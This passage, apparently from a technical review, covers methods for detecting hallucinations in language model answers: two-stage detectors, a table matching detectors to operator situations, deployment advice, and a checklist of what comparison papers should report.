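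Two further studies show roughly how large q is in practice. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that check citations, the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 citations and sent the other 237, or 21%, to a model that can use tools. At that second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 84 citations unresolved and GPT-5.4 left 22. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed each answer through up to three judges, starting with the strongest. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first judge passed on the 20% to 30% of answers on which it was least confident. Passing on more eventually lowered accuracy, probably because the later judges were weaker overall and did better only where the first was unsure. In both studies, sending on about a fifth to a third of the answers was a reasonable starting point, but the best share depends on how well the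 first stage identifies doubtful cases.

### Choosing by situation

The right detector depends mostly on what the operator can read from the model, whether graded answers are available, and how similar future questions will be to past ones.

| Situation | Start with | If the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| The API returns only text | Stated probabilities for several candidate answers | A few samples, each with a stated confidence |
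| Token probabilities, answers of a few words | Likelihood or first-token confidence | The Bayesian estimator with four or five samples |
| Hidden states, graded answers, familiar questions | A probe | Samples for the answers the probe is unsure about |
| Hidden states, no graded answers | Likelihood, or a semantic entropy probe at high volume | The Bayesian estimator |
| Questions unlike the training data | Likelihood or semantic entropy | Answers from a second model |
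| Long answers | A probe that scores each claim or name | A larger model that reads the finished answer |
| Long chains of thought | One stated confidence | A second trace, mixing confidence with agreement |
| Samples already drawn to improve the answer | Agreement among those samples | The stated confidence of each sample |

In the last row, sampling takes less extra work than a probe, the reverse of the usual order. Some systems already draw several answers and return the most common one, so the detector only has to compare them. Their operators have little reason to train a probe just to avoid sampling, although a probe could still help with errors that the samples share.

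For short answers, the likelihood score is a sensible default wherever token probabilities are available, but operators should test it on their own model. If it does poorly, the first thing to try is a prompt that demands shorter answers. Gabriel and Wang found that, with such a prompt, ten samples detected hallucinations no better than the first token did.

For an operator with graded answers, the hardest question is whether those answers will stay representative of what users ask. A company whose staff ask about the same manuals every day can train a probe and expect it to keep working. The operator of a public chatbot can't expect that, but could still use a probe on questions that resemble the training data and fall back on likelihood for the rest, as Stacey and colleagues did. The operator should also keep grading a small random sample of live answers, including some that the detector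 didn't flag, because otherwise nobody would notice a rise in missed errors.

The case for a probe is clearest for long answers. An operator without labels can start from the published annotations. If a stable error would do serious harm, as in medical advice, no detector that uses only the model's own uncertainty is enough. The system needs a second model or a search of trusted sources, at least for the claims that matter most.

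### What a paper should report

A comparison of detectors is much easier to use if it reports the following:

- The number of right and wrong answers in the test, who or what graded them, and the average length of prompts and answers.
- The total cost, including the user's answer, the samples, the comparison of meanings and any auxiliary model, in FLOPs or tokens as well as measured time. The paper should state whether samples shared the prompt and whether any of them came from saved data.
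- Sampling results for several budgets, including two and five, with a good estimator and without.
- The actual average budget of every adaptive method. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) tuned one method's stopping threshold until its average matched each budget of 4 to 8 samples. It left another method out of the main table, because that one drew about 15 samples per question even at its most economical setting.
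- Likelihood and answer length as baselines, scored on the same answers.
- The number of labels each detector used, how much tuning it received, and its results on unfamiliar questions.
- A paired confidence interval for the difference between detectors.
- Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, together with the share of answers that were false, so that readers can work out how many flags would be correct.
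- For a two-stage detector, the share of answers it sent on, the share of errors that the first stage let through, and the result of spending the same budget evenly on all questions.
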